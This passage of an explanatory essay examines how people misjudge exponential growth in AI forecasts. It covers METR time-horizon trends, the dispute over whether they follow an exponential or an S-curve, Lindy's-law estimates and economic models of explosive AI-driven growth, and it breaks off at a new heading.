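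This study can't show exponential growth bias, because Meikle did the compounding for the participants. People who balked at the result may have doubted that growth of 50 percent a year would last for half a century. The growth rates offered were also too far apart. At 1 percent a year, computers become 1.6 times as intelligent in 50 years, and at 25 percent they become about 70,000 times as intelligent. Participants who expected 5 percent, which gives an elevenfold increase, had to pick one of those two rates.

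### From dollars to machines

Meikle tested compounding separately by asking 455 people to estimate, without a calculator, what a dollar in a bank would be worth after 20 and 40 years. At 10 percent interest, 61 percent of participants guessed too low for year 20. At 50 percent interest, all 82 participants guessed too low for year 40. Their median error implies a median guess of about $135, when the correct answer is about $11 million. Linear growth would have given $21, so the typical participant allowed for some compounding, but only as much as 13 percent interest would produce.

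It is less clear that people make this mistake when they think about AI. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks, including some that computers had already done. The median answer for beating a professional at poker was 2020, although the program Libratus had beaten four professionals earlier that year. The median for identifying types of cancer was 2030, and 15 percent answered "never", although Meikle dates the achievement to 2016. These answers are evidence that people underestimate AI, as Meikle argues, but people who had missed the news about Libratus could make the same mistake without projecting any trend. The cancer question also did not specify how often the computer had to be right.

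Another 388 people gave dates for machines that could do most human jobs or pass a one-hour Turing test, in which a computer must convince a questioner that it is human. Meikle expected their dates to be later than those AI experts had given in earlier surveys, but they were earlier. Their median date for an even chance of machines doing most jobs was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For the Turing test, it was 2030, compared with 2040. This counts against the idea that ordinary people lag behind specialists because they can't work out compound growth. However, the experts had answered several years before, and might have given earlier dates by 2017.

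In his last study, Meikle told 909 people either that computers would soon replace humans in 50,000 American jobs or that they would help humans do them. The number would then rise each year by another 50,000, by 10 percent or by 50 percent. Participants rated how far they agreed that this would extend to essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the growth they had read about. Average agreement was 3.99 with the slowest growth and 3.63 with the fastest. Meikle had predicted this drop, but it could occur without any bias, since anyone who expects something by 2055 must also expect it by 4516. The 2055 date was also too late, because 50,000 jobs growing by 50 percent a year would reach all 125 million by 2038. People agreed less when told that computers would replace workers than when told they would help them, but faster growth did not significantly widen that gap, so Meikle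 found no sign that exponential growth bias and wishful thinking reinforce each other.

### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts with known outcomes can be judged without deciding what people ought to believe about the future. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, to predict long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, not all of which were about AI. The two groups did about equally well on these questions overall.

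Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) covering mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent (Forecasting Research Institute, September 2025). If the experts were well calibrated, about one in twelve of the events they rated at 8.6 percent should happen, so one surprise is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they are not independent, because the same improvements in language models raised scores on all the tests.

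The institute now regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best score AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. Forecasts varied widely, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent by 2030.

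The set had only 15 hard problems, so the difference between 14 and 33 percent is about three problems. According to a footnote in the institute's post, the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, far more than any single earlier model, but only two that AI had not already solved.

The experts expected progress to slow down, which is trend damping, so their mistake also doesn't look like linearising. They expected a gain of one problem out of 15, or about 7 points, by the end of 2026. Another 7 points in each of the next four years would have brought the score to about 43 percent by the end of 2030, but they predicted 33. It is sensible to expect a slowdown in a score that cannot exceed 100 percent, but they expected it much too early.

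### Other reasons for a low forecast

A forecaster who compounds perfectly will still predict far too little progress if they assume too low a growth rate. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, and this length doubles every four months. After two years it will be 96 hours. Someone who expects a doubling every seven months will predict about 16 hours. Someone who knows the current pace but extrapolates in a straight line, adding 1.5 hours every four months, will predict 10.5. An observer who sees only these two predictions can't tell which forecaster understands exponential growth.

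Forecasters may also lower their forecasts out of caution, because they have seen other trends weaken. And they may be answering a different question from the one readers have in mind. In spring 2026, the median expert in the institute's survey forecast that artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half the panel also has to agree that an AI has done so. Someone who expects AI to do most office work by 2035 could therefore consistently accept the 2050 date.

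To separate these causes, a researcher needs the growth rate people expect as well as their final forecast. The same survey allows a rough separation because it included two questions about one quantity. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of software tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success. This 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives each group's median forecasts of the horizon at the end of the year and of the date it would reach eight hours. The last two columns show when it would reach eight hours if each group's expected 2026 growth continued, first by the same percentage and then by the same number of minutes.

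| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Forecast date for 8 hours | Same percentage growth | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 2027 | 2029 |

The superforecasters' answers fit a straight line. The experts' date is about two years later than linear growth implies, and the public's is about eight years later. These two groups must have expected growth to slow sharply after 2026, or answered the two questions without comparing them. Group medians may not reflect what individuals think, so even the superforecasters' match may be a coincidence. The institute could check by running the calculation for each person separately.

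All three forecasts for the end of 2026 soon looked too low. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast and only 18 minutes below the experts'. Over a period as short as eight months, the choice between a straight line and an exponential matters much less than the growth rate and the timing of the next strong model.

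People who keep underestimating compound growth can be expected to keep raising their forecasts. The institute asked the same people in 2025 and 2026 how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the average forecast rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public. But while 15 percent of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level, 11 percent lowered theirs by more than one level.

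### Forecasts that were too high

The AI Futures Project understood compounding, but its scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress that year ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The project was especially surprised by slow progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether AI can fix problems in real software, where it had predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025.

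Errors in a growth rate compound, so even progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace can fall far short of a forecast. At that pace, growth would be about 4.5-fold where a scenario predicts tenfold, and about twentyfold where it predicts a hundredfold. Forecasters who think exponentially can therefore overshoot by as wide a margin as others undershoot.

They have also moved their dates. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the rapid rise to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves that period to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can do all coding is now 2029, two years after the superhuman programmer appears in the scenario, and Lifland's is in the early 2030s.

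One cause of the overshoot may be an overestimate of how much AI was already helping, rather than a misjudgment of growth. In a later discussion of the grading, the AI Futures Project (2026) said its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025 had been too high because it published the scenario before METR released a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It thought that by late 2025 AI was helping about as much as the original estimate for the start of the year. Other people also overestimate how useful AI currently is. In an experiment with everyday tasks, participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on average, but it saved 7.5, and those who used it became even worse at judging how much time it saved.

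If the scenario's only mistake was its starting value, its events should all arrive less than a year late. If AI is instead advancing at 65 percent of the predicted pace, an event predicted for two years after publication will happen after about three, and later events will be delayed further.

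## Exponential or S-curve: the dispute over AI time horizons

Many forecasts of fast AI progress, including those of the AI Futures Project, rely on METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete, usually measured at a 50 percent success rate. The time horizon has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers argued that the growth had already begun to slow.

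### From task results to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, that take a person from about one second to about 30 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and averaged the successful times to get each task's length. AI models then attempted each task about eight times.

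Models don't succeed at everything up to some length and fail at everything beyond it. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t. The values of h and β are chosen to fit the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

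For OpenAI's o3 model, h was about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons are four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. If o3's 80 percent horizon is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and o3 would succeed on 80 percent of 22-minute tasks and 34 percent of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long an AI can work unattended. AI models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

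The second step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draw a straight line through the points, which on this scale represents exponential growth. On Kwa and colleagues' line, the horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. As a rough check, GPT-2's horizon was two seconds in February 2019 and o3's was 110 minutes in April 2025, a 3,300-fold increase. That is nearly 12 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days, which is slightly faster than the line because o3 lies above it.

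Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line on an ordinary scale and a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date, but both fitted poorly. They decided against an S-curve because its early part looks just like an exponential. They wrote that while the trend shows no sign of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

The slope of this line is much more certain than any single horizon. If the four-hour tasks are unusually easy for AI, all the strong models get horizons that are too long, but the slope hardly changes. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Errors of this size have little effect on a six-year trend in which horizons grew several thousandfold, but they make it hard to tell whether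 the growth rate changed last summer.

Long tasks are especially scarce. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing. METR has since expanded the suite to 228 tasks. When METR (2026) used the larger suite to recalculate the time horizons of 14 models, most of the new values fell within the old confidence intervals.

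### An S-curve through the same points

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. On this curve, horizons kept getting longer after that date, but by less each month. Ge and colleagues present this as a correction to METR, which they say had put the inflection point far in the future. But Kwa and colleagues had said only that nobody could tell where it was.

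The team's best S-curve has a mean squared error of 27.37, compared with 339.93 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, since the horizons are at most a few hours. Their square roots give a typical error of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

This result is weak evidence, for three reasons. First, Ge, Bastani and Bastani compared the curves by their squared error in minutes, which gives far more weight to models with long horizons. A curve that misses o3's horizon of 110 minutes by 20 percent adds 484 squared minutes to the total error, while one that gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of two adds only 0.09. The most recent few models therefore determine almost the whole score, and they have the widest error bars. METR was not trying to minimize this error. It fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a tenfold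 miss counts the same for every model.

The second reason is that an S-curve is more flexible. It has three adjustable numbers (ceiling, steepness and inflection date), while an exponential has two. With a high enough ceiling, an S-curve can match any exponential as closely as one likes. So if both are fitted to the same points by the same rule, the S-curve can't fit worse, even if the true growth is exponential. With only 15 models, it can easily fit better by following random errors in the last few.

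The third is that the researchers scored the curves on the same models they had used to fit them, which doesn't show how well the curves predict later models. Ge, Bastani and Bastani concede much of this, acknowledging that all their tests are in-sample, that their models have more parameters than METR's and that the comparison of errors "is not fair". They describe a plateau as a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth and do not claim to have proved it.

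Their second model has a clearer rationale. It treats an AI system's capability as the product of base capability and reasoning capability, each of which follows its own S-curve. Reasoning capability is the ability to work through a problem in many steps before answering, which developers began training into models in 2024. If base capability has reached 0.9 of its maximum and reasoning 0.5, the product is 0.45. Perfect reasoning would double it to 0.9, leaving only 0.1 to gain. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for one part and 6 June 2026 for the other.

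Ge, Bastani and Bastani also prove more generally that when several such S-curves with staggered inflection points are multiplied, percentage growth slows each time one levels off. The mathematics is sound, but the plateau follows from assuming only two parts. A third breakthrough would add another S-curve and postpone it. The researchers leave it to others to judge whether another advance on the scale of reasoning is likely, although their forecast depends on the answer. They also say that their decision to multiply the parts still needs to be validated.

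The later version, *Position*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past, although METR had published results for stronger models by then. It adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Models measured afterwards

An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so we can estimate how high the first curve would go. METR's original estimates were 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If the curve passed between those values on 6 June, its ceiling lies between 220 and 274 minutes, or roughly four hours.

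METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. After correcting a calculation error in March, it put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, around three times the ceiling. The intervals are so wide that a single result could be partly luck, but in May METR added a preview of Claude Mythos with a horizon of at least 16 hours. A METR employee admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that even her January forecasts for software had quickly come to seem too conservative.

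The exponential was also too low. Doubling every 207 days from o3 gives a horizon of about five hours at the time of Opus 4.6's release. According to METR's January note, horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper, which is a doubling every three and a half months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several types of curve predicted data they hadn't been fitted to, a test the Wharton paper didn't include. Three of its four measures of capability showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. If so, the acceleration could be the steep part of a new S-curve. Kwa and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2025 that training models to act as agents might be giving a one-time boost.

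These results refute the S-curve with its inflection in June 2025, but they barely test the model that multiplies two curves. That model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. Results from before July therefore can't distinguish it from the exponential, and METR can't reliably measure the strongest models released since.

METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are "unreliable with our current task suite". To locate a model's 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50 percent somewhere beyond them, at a point that depends on the curve's assumed shape. METR leaves such models out when it fits the trend, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics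 of software, does the same when it extends the trend to tasks that take a working year. A slowdown or further acceleration since July could therefore go unnoticed.

Adding longer tasks would help, but it would also risk distorting the trend. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the data behind such forecasts, finds that new versions of a benchmark don't always keep the old scale. If the new tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests, the trend will appear to bend when METR introduces them.

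### "The Sigmoids Won't Save You"

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to the Wharton team in May 2026. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he accepts that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. He objects to people who conclude from this that AI will level off before it becomes dangerous, because they can't work out how high the ceiling is just from knowing that it exists.

Alexander gives examples of forecasters who kept predicting a slowdown too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in several countries would soon stabilize, but they kept falling. He also uses a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, which shows official forecasts of solar power. After each year's large increase, forecasters expected installations to level off or even decline, but they kept growing at about the same rate. Alexander attributes these forecasts to a "World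 Energy Organization", but they are almost certainly from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. He ranks the Wharton paper first among such mistakes, because the next model released after its analysis was far above its curve.

The solar forecasters were trend damping, and their repeated errors show that experts can go on expecting a slowdown for years without learning from their mistakes. But Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong. He doesn't count the cases in which a predicted slowdown came on time, which one would need to estimate how often such predictions fail. He does mention the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour.

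Alexander recommends that people who don't claim to understand what drives AI progress use Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has already lasted. He dates the present era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. From this he calculates a 22 percent chance that the trend will end within two years.

The figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. It will end within two years if its whole life is shorter than nine years, which means that more than seven ninths of it has already passed. At a random moment, the chance of that is two ninths, or 22 percent. In general, if a trend is t years old, the chance that it ends within another s years is

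1 − (t / (t + s))^a

with a = 1. This is a Pareto distribution, in which very long lives are rare but not negligible, and a sets how rare they are. A larger a makes long lives rarer.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". With a = 1, seven years is the median, but the mean is infinite because there is a small chance that the trend lasts extremely long. A mean of seven years requires a = 2, which raises the chance that the trend ends within two years to 40 percent. The forecast depends even more on the starting date.

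| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years, a = 1 | Chance of ending within two years, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 (Alexander's date for the first GPT model) | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019 (Alexander's choice) | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 (possible start of faster growth) | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

The last row is a fair reading of Alexander's rule, since he says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. But if growth sped up in 2024, the next change could be another acceleration, because Lindy's law gives a date for the change without predicting its direction.

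We are also probably not observing the trend at a random moment. People generally study a trend after it has become impressive, and METR began measuring horizons when AI models were good enough to attract attention. We also know something about the causes. Kwa and colleagues note that the computing power used to train leading models grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2, and that it is unclear whether companies can multiply it many times again within five years. Alexander would accept most of this, because he offers Lindy's law only as a default for people who have no better model. The 22 percent is best treated as a reminder that knowing a trend must stop sometime gives no reason to expect it to stop soon.

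Even if the trend ends in two years, time horizons that double every 207 days would by then be more than 11 times as long.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Kurzweil answered the S-curve objection in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but when vacuum tubes reached their limits, transistors took over, and then integrated circuits, so computing as a whole kept growing exponentially. A third part in the Wharton model would work similarly. The airspeed record shows that this kind of succession can stop. According to Alexander, engineers could have gone beyond ramjets, but nobody had enough reason to pay for it.

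In 2002, Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, fitted exponential and logistic curves to milestones in the history of the universe. He collected lists of milestones from 13 sources, running from the Big Bang to recent inventions, and measured how quickly they followed one another. He preferred the logistic curve and concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum. Kurzweil plotted many of the same lists in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* and saw continuing acceleration. The Wharton team and METR likewise draw different curves through the same points, and one side places the inflection close to the present. METR at least has tasks with measured times, whereas Modis's result depended on which events people chose to list.

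In *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025), Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compares doubts about AI with the first weeks of COVID-19. He recalls that commentators dismissed the pandemic when its growth already made the outcome clear. He thinks people make the same error when they see an AI make mistakes and conclude that it will never do the job. The comparison is a fair warning about the near future, but the outbreak did turn into an S-curve, often earlier than simple extrapolation implied. Epidemiologists also knew why infections were multiplying and what would eventually stop them, while nobody has a comparable account of what would stop AI progress.

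Amara's law, a popular saying that combines both kinds of error, holds that people overestimate the effects of a technology in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a California research group, but its origin is uncertain. The computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider quoted a similar maxim in 1965.

Assuming linear growth can produce this pattern if the forecaster starts out too enthusiastic. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period, someone who expects it to rise by 30 each period will overestimate it through period 7, when the forecast is 211 and the true value is 128. From period 8 the forecast is too low, and by period 10 it is 301 when the true value is 1,024. But the saying gives no dates, so its defenders can explain any disappointment by claiming that the long run hasn't arrived yet.

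### What a longer horizon changes

Even if horizons keep growing exponentially, AI's effects on society may not. Hours are a convenient unit, but capability has no natural unit. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) plots the 80 percent horizons of GPT models and labels the result an exponential trend in AI capabilities. Someone who plotted the logarithm of the same horizons would see a straight line and could just as well call progress steady.

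In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI models and estimated how difficult each task was for them. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they warn that difficulty could level off again or rise steeply among tasks longer than those in METR's present suite.

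The effect of a longer time horizon on work depends on how much of the work comes in tasks of each length. Suppose an economy's work is spread evenly over every doubling of task length from one minute to a working year of 2,000 hours. That is about 17 doublings, so each one brings about another 6 percent of the work within reach. As the horizon grows exponentially, the share of work within reach grows linearly until it reaches 100 percent. If most of the value instead lies in projects that take months, little will change for years, and then a great deal will change within a few doublings.

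Calling a task "within reach" is also generous when the AI has only a 50 percent chance of completing it. METR pointed out in its January note that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. It also noted that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. An AI with a longer horizon may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so a person will need longer to fix each failure.

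METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and clear criteria for success, and they require no knowledge of an organization's history. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the staff's times would predict. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds more closely to a day's work by a newcomer than by an experienced employee.

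AI lags further behind in other kinds of work. METR has estimated that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) cautions that the data for many areas outside software are less robust. A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, so if horizons for screen-based work also double every 207 days, they will reach the present level for software in three to four years. Firms will then need more time to adopt the technology.

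## What 20 to 30 percent annual growth would mean for everyday life

World output grows by about 3 percent a year. Some economists and AI researchers think that if AI could do most kinds of work, output could grow by 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. Amodei hopes for 20 percent in poor countries. The table shows how large an economy that starts at 1 would become at each rate. The last column shows the estimate of someone who assumes the economy grows by the same amount every year.

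| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years | Straight-line estimate for 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.34 | 2.09 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.19 | 95.4 | 6 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 | 706 | 8.5 |

A straight-line projection of an economy growing by 3 percent a year is only 16 percent too low after 25 years, but at 30 percent growth the economy would be 83 times as large as projected. The difference between two high rates is also easy to misjudge. After 25 years, an economy growing by 30 percent a year is more than seven times as large as one growing by 20 percent.

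People also make large errors at much lower growth rates. *How laypeople and experts misperceive the effect of economic growth* (Christandl and Fetchenhauer, 2009) reports four experiments in which both groups clearly underestimated the effect of any growth rate above 1 percent, though the experts did so less. Rewards for accuracy made no difference, and presenting the growth as a financial investment helped only slightly.

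In one task, the correct answer was 238.64 percent, the total increase from 25 years of growth at 5 percent a year. About nine in ten participants guessed too low, according to a passage quoted in Bet On It's *Pessimistic Bias Strikes Again?*, and only 10 to 15 percent gave an answer between half and twice the correct one. Someone who added 5 percent 25 times would have answered 125 percent, which is within that range because half the correct answer is about 119 percent. At least 74 percent of participants must therefore have guessed lower than they would have by adding, so adding instead of compounding can't be the whole explanation. Christandl and Fetchenhauer found that people used several unsuitable methods of calculation.

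The economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the Bet On It post, asks whether people would have made the same mistake about algae growth. If so, he thinks the study is mainly about innumeracy, not economics. He is probably right, because Wagenaar and Timmers had already found much the same mistake with duckweed.

### How AI could make growth explosive

Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, so 30 percent seems absurd. Over a much longer period, though, growth has accelerated. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, reports that world growth first exceeded 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900, so the second tenfold increase took far less time than the first. Davidson warns that the older data are less reliable.

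He attributes the acceleration to a feedback loop in which new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880 because families in richer countries began to have fewer children, and growth stopped accelerating. If AI could replace human workers, including researchers, extra output would buy more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. That would restore the loop without population growth.

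Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write the loop as two equations:

Y = A × K^β

growth rate of A ∝ I^λ / A^φ

Y is output, A is the level of technology and K is capital, which now includes the AI systems and robots that do the work. β measures how much more output comes from more capital. I is spending on research, λ is how strongly research responds to that spending, and φ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates if

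β + λ/φ > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu take 0.32 as the value of λ/φ, from a study of the American economy. Doubling research spending then eventually raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If machines do all the work, it is reasonable to assume twice as many machines produce twice as much, so β is 1. An economy that doubles both its machines and its research then produces 2.5 times the output. It can reinvest more than it needs for the next doubling, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. With human workers, β is only about 0.3, and the same investment raises output by a factor of 1.54, which is not enough for another doubling, so growth does not accelerate.

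Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could pass 30 percent without any new ideas, if AI workers are cheap enough. In their model, this requires a cost per AI worker of at most

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that a society invests. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. Investing 20 percent of output would then be sufficient, and many countries have managed that. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. If it is ten times higher, the cost is $150,000 and society would have to invest everything it produces. Cheaper chips would lower the cost again, while robots, which the estimate leaves out, would raise it.

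*GATE* (2025), from the research organization Epoch AI, models the loop in more detail. Investment buys computing power and better software, these automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. The model includes some real obstacles. For example, building machines quickly costs more per machine, and tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. But it leaves all investment decisions to an imaginary planner who wants the best for everyone and knows how automation will unfold. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20 percent of world output into AI, which Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* calls unrealistic.

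The planner also doesn't need anyone's consent. The model has no elections, planning hearings or strikes, and workers whose tasks AI takes over either move to other tasks at once, with no time spent retraining, or never work again. *GATE* can show that fast growth is possible if people and institutions adjust without friction, but it isn't evidence that they would.

Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation is also plausible. In the expert survey he cites, every respondent thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. Respondents saw a reminder of growth in the 20th century, but not of the longer record or of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI learns to do nearly all human work.

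### Weak links

In 2019, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that growth could explode if AI automated all production and all research, but that a few remaining human tasks could prevent it. The usual way to express this is to treat output as a combination of many tasks:

Y = (Σ aᵢ xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and aᵢ is its importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so as xᵢ grows without limit, its term in the sum shrinks to zero and the other terms still limit output. For example, an airline with unlimited free ticketing software still needs planes and crews.

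Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this to calculate the most that an economy could gain from automating a group of tasks. If those tasks account for a share S of all costs and AI does an infinite amount of them for free, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − S))^(σ/(1−σ))

If work at a computer accounts for a third of costs and the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3, making that work free and unlimited would multiply output by 1.5^0.43, or 1.19. This is a gain of only 19 percent, or less than 2 percent a year if it takes ten years to arrive.

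The 19 percent figure assumes that the former office workers do nothing else. If there were as many of them as manual workers, and they all took manual jobs and did them equally well, the manual workforce would double. By the same equation, output would rise by 48 percent. Whether that happens depends on human-paced change, because an accountant needs years to become a good electrician.

The difference is much larger when AI can do more. The next table shows the gain from automating 90 percent of tasks. In the last column, all the labor and capital freed by automation moves to the remaining 10 percent, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's version. Growth rates in brackets apply if the whole gain arrives over ten years.

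| Elasticity of substitution | Freed workers and machines stay idle | They move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7 times the output (10% a year) | 27 times (39% a year) |
| 0.5 | 10 times (26% a year) | 100 times (58% a year) |

So even with Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity, growth could be explosive for a decade if everything moved to where it was needed. The actual result would presumably fall between the table's columns, since some people can retrain but office towers are hard to turn into hospitals. The table also leaves out how long it takes to automate 90 percent of tasks. If that took 40 years, the 27-fold gain would average less than 9 percent a year.

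The right elasticity is also disputed. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on US estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labor, but Jones and Tonetti's σ describes substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti point out that the two differ once firms can respond to high wages by automating, so the US estimates don't settle the matter.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with steady growth. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite incomes are impossible, so this result is a sign that the equations leave out some limit.

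Their historical evidence depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks American firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If firms automated tasks at half the rate in ChatGPT's answers, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. They describe their numbers as preliminary.

Critics mostly accept the equations but dispute the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Charles Jones allows for. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, since they hold everything else back. If AI took over 1 percent of tasks every year, growth would be slow for decades and then extremely fast. Both sides would therefore expect a long period of modest growth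 first, so seeing one wouldn't show which side is right.

Laws can create weak links too, for example by requiring a human judge in every court. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such laws would last when the gains from breaking them are so large. They cite England's bans on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers defeated between the 1780s and the 1840s. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a technology from others, but weaker evidence that a country will let machines replace its own judges.

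Some results fall between the extremes. RAND, an American research organization, compared a world in which AI only assists people with one in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the second world. That would be a historic change, but growth would still be far below 30 percent.

### One household at 25 percent growth

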